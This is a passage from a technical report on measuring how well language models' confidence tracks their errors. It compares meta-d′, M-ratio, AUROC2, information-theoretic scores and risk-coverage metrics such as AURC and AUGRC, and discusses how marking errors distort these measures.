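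They fit the two answers separately because people may have different standards for each. In one of their examples, an ideal observer has a Type-2 hit rate of 59% and a false alarm rate of 14%. If it becomes stricter about "negative" answers and laxer about "positive" ones, the pooled false alarm rate stays at 14% but the pooled hit rate drops to 54%. A curve drawn from the pooled data would appear to show a loss of sensitivity even though only the standards had changed.

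To check that meta-d′ detects information lost in confidence ratings, Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials by an observer with a d′ of 2. The observer answered from the evidence x but rated its confidence from x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted meta-d′ was 1.07, just over half the value of 2 expected if the ratings had used the same evidence as the answers.

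Meta-d′ measures how well an observer's confidence ratings pick out its errors, while M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′, the observer's sensitivity on the task itself. Two observers with a meta-d′ of 1 have confidence ratings that pick out errors equally well. If one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2, their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5, meaning the first observer's ratings reflect all of its task sensitivity and the second's reflect only half. Maniscalco and Lau call meta-d′ a measure of absolute sensitivity and M-ratio a measure of relative sensitivity, which this report calls metacognitive efficiency.

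The method rests on strong assumptions. The evidence has to be a single number with two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, and the task has to have two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers, which rules out most of what people ask chatbots. Maniscalco and Lau show that if the real distributions have different widths, the data can look as though the observer has better insight into one answer than the other. Meta-d′ also describes insight without explaining it, because many different mechanisms could produce the same value.

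### Three language models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean chose tasks that fit these requirements. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 one sentence at a time and asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. The three tasks were to judge whether the sentence's sentiment was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each model did 20,000 trials of the sentiment task, where errors were rare, and 10,000 of each of the others.

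| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
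| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were well above 0 and reliably below 1, so the models' stated confidence carried a good deal of information about their errors, but less than an ideal observer's would have.

GPT-5 used about the same share of the available information when judging sentiment as when telling speech from writing (M-ratios of 0.86 and 0.87), although AUROC2 alone would suggest that it knows its errors much better on sentiment (0.87 against 0.73). DeepSeek's AUROC2 fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words, again with no significant change in M-ratio. Mistral's M-ratio did change, from 0.90 on sentiment to 0.77 and 0.69 on the other two tasks, so a model's efficiency on one task doesn't always predict its efficiency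 on another.

In these data, AUROC2 follows how good a model is at the task (d′) more closely than how efficiently it monitors itself (M-ratio). Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC2 had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. Its rank correlation with M-ratio, calculated from the same table, was 0.67.

AUROC2 and M-ratio can rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean found both differences statistically significant. They chose this pair to illustrate the disagreement, and it differs in both model and task, which a fair comparison normally wouldn't. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. Both ranked GPT-5 first even on the missing-words task, where its d′ was more than twice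 that of the other models.

Differences in d′ don't explain all of the gaps in AUROC2. With a finely graded scale, an ideal observer whose d′ equalled GPT-5's meta-d′ would score about 0.88 on sentiment and 0.80 on speech or writing. GPT-5 matched this on sentiment but fell well short on speech or writing, probably because the models used the full five-point scale only on sentiment. On the other tasks they gave many answers the same rating, and ties pull AUROC2 towards 0.5. The reversal between DeepSeek and Mistral doesn't depend on these ties, since the same calculation gives 0.83 and 0.77 for that pair.

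AUROC2 is the more useful measure for filtering out a model's mistakes, because it describes how well the filter will work on that task, whatever the reason. Something like M-ratio is needed to tell whether a model monitors itself well, or whether a new training method has improved its monitoring and not just its answers.

A result on the sentiment task shows how the criterion can affect confidence. When DeepSeek and Mistral gave their lowest rating, they were wrong more than half the time, so they would have done better to switch to the other answer. This involved under 2% of trials. Servajean and Servajean attribute it to where the models' cutoffs lay, an explanation that signal detection theory allows. A model that is reluctant to say "positive" will answer "negative" even when the evidence leans slightly positive, and those answers will usually be wrong.

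### Changing the confidence scale

The ratings also depend on the scale the evaluator offers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked seven models for confidence on five scales, from 0–5 to 0–100. All seven scored best on the 0–20 scale. By the paper's own version of M-ratio, the average was 0.82 on the 0–20 scale and 0.76 on the 0–100 scale, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 and 0.92 respectively.

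Unusual scales caused more problems. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69 because the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of one model's ratings were clearly outside the permitted range.

The first-order tasks were three standard benchmarks: 1,000 four-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, the 1,319 school maths problems of the GSM8K test set, which need a numerical answer, and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. None of these tasks has two kinds of stimulus, so the usual d′ can't be calculated. Dai and Wang instead calculate a "d′" from how often confidence in right and wrong answers exceeds a cutoff, and a "meta-d′" from the same kind of comparison. Both halves of the ratio therefore describe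 confidence, and dividing one by the other doesn't correct for how good the model is at the task. GPT-5.2's 0.92 can't be compared with the 0.86 that GPT-5 scored on sentiment.

This matters less for comparing scales within one model, since each model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales. A bigger worry is that their meta-d′ is in effect the Type-2 d′ that Barrett and colleagues warn against, with confidence counted as high when it is above 90% or 95% of the range. Models report some numbers more often than others, and which numbers these are depends on the scale. Changing the scale can therefore move answers across the cutoff, which changes a Type-2 d′ even if the model's ability to rank its answers stays the same.

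GPT-5.2's meta-d′ on the 0–100 scale is 1.84 in the main results, but the figures for the three benchmarks average 1.79. This difference of 0.05 is more than half the 0.08 improvement from switching to the 0–20 scale. The paper also reports that GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the GSM8K problems, although leading models had passed 90% by 2024, so the marking may have rejected correct answers.

Dai and Wang's results are good evidence that the choice of scale affects the measurement, and the large drop on the 60–100 scale would be hard to explain otherwise. They are weaker evidence that 0–20 is the best scale. Expected calibration error also improved on the 0–20 scale, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2, but better calibration does not necessarily mean better sensitivity.

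### Is M-ratio really independent of performance?

Psychologists adopted M-ratio because they expected it to be unaffected by how hard the task is or how readily someone gives high confidence ratings. Later work has found that both affect it somewhat. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025), the most thorough test, compared 17 measures on six large human datasets. In each dataset, people made two-choice judgments about what they saw and rated their confidence.

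Rahnev tested whether the measures depend on performance by comparing people's scores on easy and hard versions of the same task. Making dots easier to count or a pattern easier to see shouldn't change how well people know their own errors, so a good measure should give the same score on both versions. To test whether the measures depend on confidence bias, Rahnev recoded the confidence ratings to lean towards the low or the high end of the scale. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, where 0 is ideal.

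| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher confidence ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| AUROC2 divided by its ideal value | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |

AUROC2 rises greatly when the task gets easier. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which gives M-ratio, removes nearly all of this effect but slightly overcorrects, so people look a little less efficient on easy tasks. Subtracting d′ instead overcorrects by much more. M-ratio also rises somewhat when people give higher confidence ratings overall. This could matter for LLMs, which tend to give ratings near the top of the scale, some much more than others. A small difference in M-ratio between two models might only reflect how high their ratings are.

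M-ratio is also unstable when d′ is low, because d′ is its denominator. If a model's true d′ is 0.3 and its meta-d′ is 0.2, its M-ratio is 0.67, but underestimating d′ by 0.1 raises the ratio to 1. With a d′ of 3 and a meta-d′ of 2, the same error raises it only from 0.67 to 0.69. Rahnev advises choosing tasks with a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy. Servajean and Servajean's data show that a d′ above 1 may still not be enough for fine comparisons. With a d′ of 1.24 and 10,000 trials, Mistral's M-ratio on missing words could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.81.

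Mixing easy and hard questions tends to inflate the scores. If half the questions are trivial and half nearly impossible, an observer can separate most of its right answers from its wrong ones by noticing which half a question belongs to. Psychologists can avoid this by keeping the difficulty constant, but collections of real sentences or exam questions nearly always vary in difficulty. The M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 may therefore be somewhat too high. Comparisons between models on the same sentences should be less affected, although a sentence that is easy for one model isn't always easy for another.

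M-ratio is also not very reliable in people. When 70 people did the same task on six days, M-ratios based on 400 trials a day had a day-to-day reliability of only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. This makes it difficult to correlate M-ratio with other traits. AUROC2 reached 0.73, but Rahnev suspects that much of this comes from its dependence on d′, which is itself fairly stable. LLMs are easier to evaluate in one respect, because evaluators can run thousands of trials under identical conditions.

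Rahnev still recommends M-ratio as the default because no alternative is clearly better. Each alternative was either worse on at least one important test or about as good but much less established. Meta-noise, one of the second group, comes from an explicit model of how random errors enter confidence ratings. Confidence bias shifts meta-noise and M-ratio in opposite directions, so a finding that holds on both is unlikely to be a product of that bias. Rahnev expects model-based measures like this to replace M-ratio eventually. Servajean and Servajean cite several of M-ratio's critics but reach the same practical conclusion as Rahnev, at least for two-choice tasks.

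Rahnev also warns that an M-ratio below 1 can have more than one explanation. The usual one is that information was lost between the decision and the confidence rating. But an observer with full access to its evidence would also score below 1 if its confidence cutoffs shifted from trial to trial, so that the same evidence earned a 4 on one occasion and a 3 on another. DeepSeek's M-ratios of around 0.7 could have either explanation. Similarly, an M-ratio above 1 may mean that the observer gained more information after answering, or only that the questions varied in difficulty.

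## What can be measured when answers are free text?

Most questions people ask chatbots don't come with a list of options, so meta-d′ and M-ratio, which require two-choice tasks, can't be used on them. Most of the 17 measures Rahnev compared have the same restriction. AUROC2 works on free text because it needs only a mark (right or wrong) and a confidence value for each answer.

### Why M-ratio fails on open questions

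When a model labels sentences as positive or negative, d′ is computed from its labels and meta-d′ from its confidence in them. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't belong to one of two classes, and it has more than two possible answers. An evaluator can still compute d′ by treating right answers as one kind of stimulus and wrong answers as the other, and counting confidence above some midpoint as the response "right". Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness by confidence.

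Suppose the confidence values of a model's right answers form one bell curve, and those of its wrong answers form another of the same width, D standard deviations away. The formula for d′ gives D. Fitting meta-d′ to the finer levels of confidence also gives D, because the same two curves produced those levels. M-ratio is therefore 1 whether confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones (D = 0.5) or separates them very well (D = 3).

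Cacioli makes this argument in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, after using M-ratio on open questions in the first version. If the two curves have different widths, M-ratio can still differ from 1, but it then measures the difference in width. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ratio of the widths.

Servajean and Servajean are more permissive, saying that evaluators can apply meta-d′ to open questions by relabelling the answers "correct" or "incorrect", but they warn that some of its assumptions may then fail. Checking those assumptions doesn't solve Cacioli's problem, because M-ratio is 1 even when the curves have exactly the right shape. Meta-d′ computed from relabelled answers can still measure sensitivity, but there is no independent d′ to divide it by.

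Turning the questions into multiple choice would give a separate d′, but for a different task. In the companion paper *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli gave models 2,000 trivia questions with four options each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked the right option 97.5% of the time, but it got only about 58% of trivia questions right when it had to produce the answer itself. Recognising the right answer among four options is much easier than recalling it, so multiple-choice performance is a poor baseline for confidence in free-text answers.

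### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that needs no bell curves. It asks how much a confidence rating reduces an evaluator's uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If a share p of answers is right, the uncertainty before seeing any confidence ratings is the entropy

$$H(\text{correct}) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all of them are. The reduction in entropy from knowing the confidence is the mutual information between correctness and confidence. Dividing it by the original entropy gives normalised metacognitive information:

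$$\frac{H(\text{correct})-H(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

A score of 0 means that confidence says nothing about correctness, and 1 means that it settles the matter. System B from the first section gave 75 answers with high confidence and 25 with low confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75 | 73 | 0.177 bits |
| Low | 25 | 7 | 0.855 bits |
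| All answers | 100 | 80 | 0.722 bits |

The average entropy after seeing the confidence is 0.75 × 0.177 + 0.25 × 0.855 = 0.347 bits. Confidence removes 0.375 of the original 0.722 bits, a score of 0.52. In one of Dayan's examples, a person judged which way a pattern tilted and was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence ones. There, confidence removes 0.094 of 0.593 bits, a score of 0.16.

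Small samples inflate the score. Mutual information can't be negative, so chance patterns in a meaningless confidence signal always count as information. With 100 answers, 80% accuracy and eight levels of confidence, such a signal would score about 0.07 on average. With 5,000 answers, it would score close to 0.001. The usual correction is a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the confidence values among the answers, recalculates the information each time, and subtracts the average from the real result. Cacioli used 2,000 shuffles.

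The measured information also depends on the number of confidence levels and where the boundaries between them fall. In the human data that Dayan analysed, it rose as the number of levels increased from two to ten. In one simulation with four levels, moving the boundaries changed it from 0.10 to 0.12 bits. Evaluators should therefore use the same binning rule for every model they compare.

Mutual information also ignores the order of the labels. A model that wrote "certain" after every wrong answer and "guessing" after every right one would get a perfect score. Dayan presents this as a consequence of measuring information alone. An evaluator has to check separately that accuracy rises with confidence, as Cacioli did.

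Researchers disagree about whether Dayan's measure suits tasks with many possible answers. Cacioli cites Fitousi's *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) as support for using it there, but Fitousi says it doesn't apply to such tasks and proposes a more general measure. Dayan's formula needs only a mark and a confidence level, so an evaluator can calculate it for any question. Fitousi's version uses the full table of stimuli, responses and confidence levels, which works for four stimuli and four responses but not for thousands of questions that each have their own answer.

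A more serious limitation is that normalised metacognitive information still depends on how easy the task is. An ideal observer in a two-choice task would score 0.06 with a d′ of 1, 0.19 with a d′ of 2 and 0.32 with a d′ of 3. Dividing by entropy corrects for the number of errors, but not for how hard they are to spot. Dayan's second version divides by the ideal observer's information instead and behaves much like M-ratio, but it needs a d′. So on open questions an evaluator can measure metacognitive sensitivity but has no good way to measure efficiency in the sense of the previous section.

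### A finding that reversed and then disappeared

Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Base (the same model before its training as an assistant), Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 factual questions from Natural Questions at each of seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. A program marked an answer right if it matched an accepted answer exactly or very closely.

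The first version of the paper, from March 2026, ranked the models by M-ratio. In April, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) cited the result for "fully inverted rankings" of metacognitive efficiency and task performance. In mid-July Cacioli replaced M-ratio with normalised metacognitive information, and the order of the models reversed. Mistral, the least accurate at 43%, now had the most informative confidence, with a score of 0.33, while Gemma, the most accurate at 60%, had the least informative, with 0.14. Cacioli suggested that better models might make subtler mistakes that are harder to detect.

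Two weeks later a third version withdrew this finding too. The marking program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, largely because it penalised long answers. With better marking, the rank correlation between accuracy and information was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions, so accuracy no longer predicted how informative a model's confidence was.

A human check of 1,200 marks for the companion paper had already found that the program missed 30% of matches. Cacioli judged this harmless to comparisons, arguing that the same questions produce the same wordy answers at every temperature. That argument is reasonable when comparing one model at different temperatures, but it fails when one model is wordier than another.

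The corrected scores for each subject show how much Mistral's position changed:

| Subject | Llama Base | Llama Instruct | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.331 | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.269 | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.284 | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.084 |
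| Science and technology | 0.256 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.079 |

Before the correction, Mistral had the highest score in all four subjects that Cacioli reported. It now leads in none and is behind both Llama models in five of the six.

### What survived the correction

The models' overall scores still differ, with the highest 1.98 times the lowest, and Gemma is last on both sets of questions. The order of the others is less certain. When people checked 630 more answers from seven models, 18% of those the improved marker still rejected were correct, and this rate varied by a factor of 2.4 between models.

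Science and technology is the weakest subject for all four models. The gap is clear for Llama Instruct, but Gemma's science score is only 0.005 below its geography score. The models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Scores may be lower on science because the questions lead to more plausible mistakes, or because the marker handles scientific terms less well than names. A single score for a model can hide large differences between subjects. For example, Gemma's confidence carries more than three times as much information on pop culture as on science.

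As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the scores of three of the models varied by no more than 0.03, although accuracy fell. Llama Base's scores varied by 0.10. The companion paper, however, found that AUROC2 rose with temperature for all three models it tested. That paper used the original marks, a wider range of temperatures and 20 equally wide confidence bins, which can hide differences if most answers fall in the top few bins. The method clearly affects the scores, because before the correction the two papers reported AUROC2s of 0.71 and 0.86 for Mistral on TriviaQA at the same temperature.

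Cacioli also calculated how much accuracy would improve if each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Accuracy would rise from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama Instruct, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Across the four models, the gain had a perfect rank correlation with metacognitive information.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match exactly one time in 24, and here some agreement is almost guaranteed because both quantities come from the same marks and confidence values. The maximum possible gain also depends on accuracy, and was 37 points for Gemma but 48 for Llama Base. Llama Instruct gained 59% of its maximum, Llama Base 55% and Gemma 47%, so Llama Instruct ranks ahead of Llama Base on this measure. Gemma still ranks last, so the practical conclusion about it holds.

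### How marking errors distort measures of metacognition

Every measure of whether confidence tracks correctness relies on a person or program to judge which answers are correct. How much errors in this judgment distort the measure depends on whether they are related to confidence.

Suppose a marker wrongly rejects some right answers at random, so that a share r of the answers it marks wrong are actually right. Confidence can't separate these from the other right answers better than chance, so the measured AUROC2 is

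$$(1-r)\times\text{true AUROC2}+r\times 0.5$$

If the true value is 0.85 and r is 18%, the evaluator will measure 0.79. If two models both have a true value of 0.85, but r is 10% for one and 24% for the other, the evaluator will measure 0.82 and 0.77. Even random errors can therefore create a false difference between models when they are more frequent for one model than for the other.

Marking errors related to confidence are worse than random ones, because they can raise the score as well as lower it. Correcting the marking lowered Mistral's scores in all four subjects reported before the correction. If the errors had been random, they would have made Mistral's confidence look less informative than it was, and correcting them should have raised the scores. The marker must have rejected right answers more often when Mistral's confidence was low, which made its confidence look better at identifying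 wrong answers than it was.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight confidence signals on four models and four datasets, using seven automatic markers to grade the answers. Changing only the marker changed which signals came out best. Several markers that measured word overlap favoured short answers. Some confidence signals did too, such as the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every extra token. This shared bias made those signals look better at detecting errors than they were. Using an answer's length as the confidence signal did quite well with several of these markers, but came last when another LLM did the marking.

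Santilli and colleagues also had people mark 450 answers, and LLM judges agreed with them most closely. But if the same model supplies both the marks and the confidence, it may give high confidence to the same mistakes it marks as correct.

Later studies suggest the size of the problem varies. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) marked answers to 790 questions first by word overlap and then with a small LLM. The share marked correct rose from 26% to 55%, but the AUROC2 of the confidence signal rose only from 0.57 to 0.60, a change well within the margin of error. So a marking method can be very wrong about accuracy with little effect on measured sensitivity, although this signal was so close to chance that it had little sensitivity to lose.

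*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested 13 models on 17,420 self-evaluations and found that average confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct ones than for incorrect ones. To check whether marking errors explained this result, the study flipped 10–30% of the marks at random and separately reanalysed only the cases where three judges agreed. The random flips are nearly worthless as a check on this finding, since they shrink a gap and this one was already close to zero. The reanalysis is more convincing because the gap was still only 0.008 with unanimous marks. However, the study's main score, which combines several aspects of self-evaluation, rose from 0.073 to 0.320 on those cases, so its absolute value depends heavily on which marks the evaluator accepts.

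Some scoring errors arise in extracting the answer from a model's output rather than in judging whether it is correct. In an audit of 420 items for the MIRROR benchmark, Wang found 42 disagreements between human and automatic labels. Of these, 35 came from one experiment, where a program had misread the format of the answers. Wang finds it reassuring that these 35 were not genuine labelling errors, but a misread answer still gets the wrong score. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since five raters agreed unanimously on 85.5% of a separate set of 600 items.

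Evaluators can use a small human-marked sample to correct their estimate of a model's overall accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a correction that treats the automatic marker like an imperfect medical test. If the marker accepts 70% of right answers, 1% of wrong answers and 43% of all answers, the model's true accuracy is (0.43 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or 61%. The correction doesn't identify which answers were marked wrongly, so it can't correct AUROC2 or metacognitive information. To correct those measures, evaluators need to check the marker's error rate separately for each model, at both high and low confidence.

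Marking errors also affect decisions about when a system should answer. *SCOPE* (2026) tested a method that sets a confidence threshold to keep an LLM judge's error rate below 10%. When up to 20% of the labels used to set the threshold were randomly wrong, the error rate stayed below the limit, but the threshold became stricter. At 20%, many judges accepted almost no cases.

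## How is the trade-off between answering more and erring less measured?

A system that withholds its least confident answers makes fewer mistakes but answers fewer questions. Engineers have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, when they wanted character-reading machines to reject symbols they would probably misread. Researchers now call this approach selective prediction, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern neural networks.

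A selective predictor has two parts. A model produces an answer to each question, and a rule decides whether to release it. The usual rule is a threshold: release the answer if its confidence is at least t, and otherwise abstain. Let gᵢ be 1 if the system releases answer i and 0 if it abstains, and let eᵢ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For n questions,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\,g_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i}$$

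Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. System B from the first section gave 75 answers at 97% confidence, 2 of them wrong, and 25 at 30% confidence, 18 of them wrong. With a confidence threshold of 50%, its coverage is 75% and its selective risk is 2/75, or 2.7%. With no threshold, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 20%.

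Lowering the threshold step by step traces a risk-coverage curve. Models A and B from the section on calibration each get 80 of 100 questions right. Model A has the same confidence in every answer, so it can only withhold answers at random, and its risk is 20% at every coverage. Model B ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones, so its risk is 0 up to 80% coverage. Beyond that, every extra answer is wrong, and its risk at coverage c is (c − 0.8)/c.

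| Coverage | Model A's risk | System B's risk | Model B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 7.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 14.2% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Like AUROC2, the curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, so Model B's is the best possible for its accuracy.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

The best place on the curve depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a blank. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − λ(1 − p). Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which means

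$$p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.8 when λ is 4, and 0.99 when λ is 100.

This is a version of the optimal rule in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow gave an error a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c. With those penalties, the system should answer when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. The two versions match when c is 1/(1 + λ). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If the threshold is 0.8, the system should answer whether its chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96.

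Miscalibration matters when it puts confidence on the wrong side of the threshold. With λ at 4, Model B should abstain below 80% confidence. Its lowest confidence is 90%, so it answers everything and scores 80 − 4 × 20 = 0. With λ at 100, the threshold is 99.01%, just above the 99% it gives its right answers, so it abstains on everything and again scores 0. A threshold of 95%, chosen from past results, would earn it 80 points in both cases. A perfect ranking is therefore enough for someone who can fit a threshold to marked answers, but a system that has to apply a stated penalty by itself also needs calibrated confidence.

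Chow also related the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections to the threshold, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) applies to measurements in physics. At the best threshold, borderline answers are wrong with probability exactly c. Someone deciding whether to lower a threshold should therefore look at the error rate of the extra answers, because the overall error rate can mislead. When λ is 4, c is 20%, which is also System B's error rate if it answers everything. But 72% of its low-confidence answers are wrong, so it scores 73 − 4 × 2 = 65 points if it withholds them and 0 if it releases them.

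Often nobody can say what λ should be. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting a penalty for a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. The alternative is to set a limit on selective risk and answer as many questions as possible within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares this approach with Chow's. A limit is easier to explain than a penalty, but it applies to an average, so reliable answers can offset unreliable ones. With a limit of 10%, System B could answer 84% of the questions, and the last 9% would come from the group that is wrong 72% of the time.

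### Summarising the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages from 0 to 100%. Lower is better. Model A's AURC is 0.20, and Model B's is

$$\int_{0.8}^{1}\frac{c-0.8}{c}\,dc = 0.2 - 0.8\ln 1.25 \approx 0.02$$

System B's AURC is 0.05. If a model makes mistakes, even a perfect ranking leaves AURC above zero, because the system has to release all of them at full coverage. With an overall error rate of e, the lowest possible AURC is e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). Subtracting this minimum from the actual AURC gives the excess AURC, which is 0.18 for Model A, 0.03 for System B and 0 for Model B.

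For a particular use, a single point on the curve may be more helpful. A team that can check 20% of answers by hand needs to know the risk at 80% coverage, which is 20% for Model A, 7% for System B and 0 for Model B. A team that can tolerate a 10% error rate needs to know the coverage at that risk, which is 0 for Model A, 84% for System B and 89% for Model B.

AURC gives confident mistakes far more weight than hesitant ones. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that it is an error rate in which each error has the weight

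$$-\ln(1-G)$$

where G is the share of answers with no more confidence than that one. The weight is 0.1 for an error at the 10th percentile of confidence, 0.7 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile. The average weight is 1, which is why a random ranking has an AURC equal to its error rate. Zhou and colleagues also show that estimates of AURC from a finite sample are generally biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows.

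Because of this weighting, one mistake can change AURC a lot in a small test. If a model answers 100 questions and its most confident answer is wrong, that mistake adds 0.05 to AURC, as much as System B's entire score. A mistake in its least confident answer adds 0.0001.

### The case for AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this weighting makes AURC a poor way to compare methods. Suppose Systems C and D each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. Nine of System C's mistakes have the lowest confidence of all its answers, but the tenth has the highest. Each of System D's mistakes has more confidence than 12 of its 90 right answers and less than the other 78. System C separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better (an AUROC2 of 0.90 against 0.87), but its AURC is about three times as high (0.06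 against 0.02).

Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Of the first method's 446 errors, a few very confident ones were mostly responsible for the worse score. The pictures it got wrong so confidently were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also magnify the marking errors described in the previous section.

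Their replacement divides the number of released mistakes by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. They call this generalised risk. The area under its curve is AUGRC, and it depends only on accuracy and AUROC2:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC2})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where a is accuracy. The first term is the cost of poor ranking, and the second is the cost of mistakes that remain even with a perfect ranking. Model A scores 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.10, and Model B scores 0.02. System C now does better than System D (0.014 against 0.017), because a mistake's weight rises only in proportion to its rank.

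The choice between the two areas affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence signals on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three signals on five of the six datasets.

The argument for AUGRC is strongest for researchers comparing methods without a particular use in mind. A user who will release only the 10 most confident answers out of 100 should still choose System D, which makes no mistakes among those 10, over System C, which makes one. To make that choice, the user needs to compare the systems' risk at 10% coverage instead of their AUGRC.

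### Accuracy can produce a good curve

The right-hand end of a risk-coverage curve is the model's overall error rate, regardless of its confidence scores. A more accurate model's curve therefore ends lower, and may be lower throughout, even if its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct. A model with 95% accuracy and random confidence has an AURC of 0.05, the same as System B, whose confidence identifies 18 of its 20 errors.

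AUGRC also depends on accuracy. At 80% accuracy, a perfect ranking scores 0.02 and a random one scores 0.10. At 95% accuracy, a random ranking scores 0.025, almost as good as a perfect ranking at 80%. Traub and colleagues intend this dependence, since a user benefits from receiving fewer wrong answers however the system avoids them, but it means that neither area measures metacognition.

Excess AURC still varies with accuracy, although it was designed to remove that effect. A random ranking has an excess of 0.35 at 50% accuracy, 0.18 at 80% and 0.05 at 95%. An evaluator who wants to know why one curve is lower than another should report accuracy and AUROC2 alongside excess AURC.

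Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that AURC can improve while AUROC2 gets worse. They trained three open models to answer factual questions more accurately, without rewarding abstention, and tested four confidence signals on three sets of questions. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, and AURC improved in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, signal and question set. AUROC2 got worse in many of those 28. In those cases, the models gave fewer wrong answers because they were more accurate, even though their confidence had become less informative about which answers were right.

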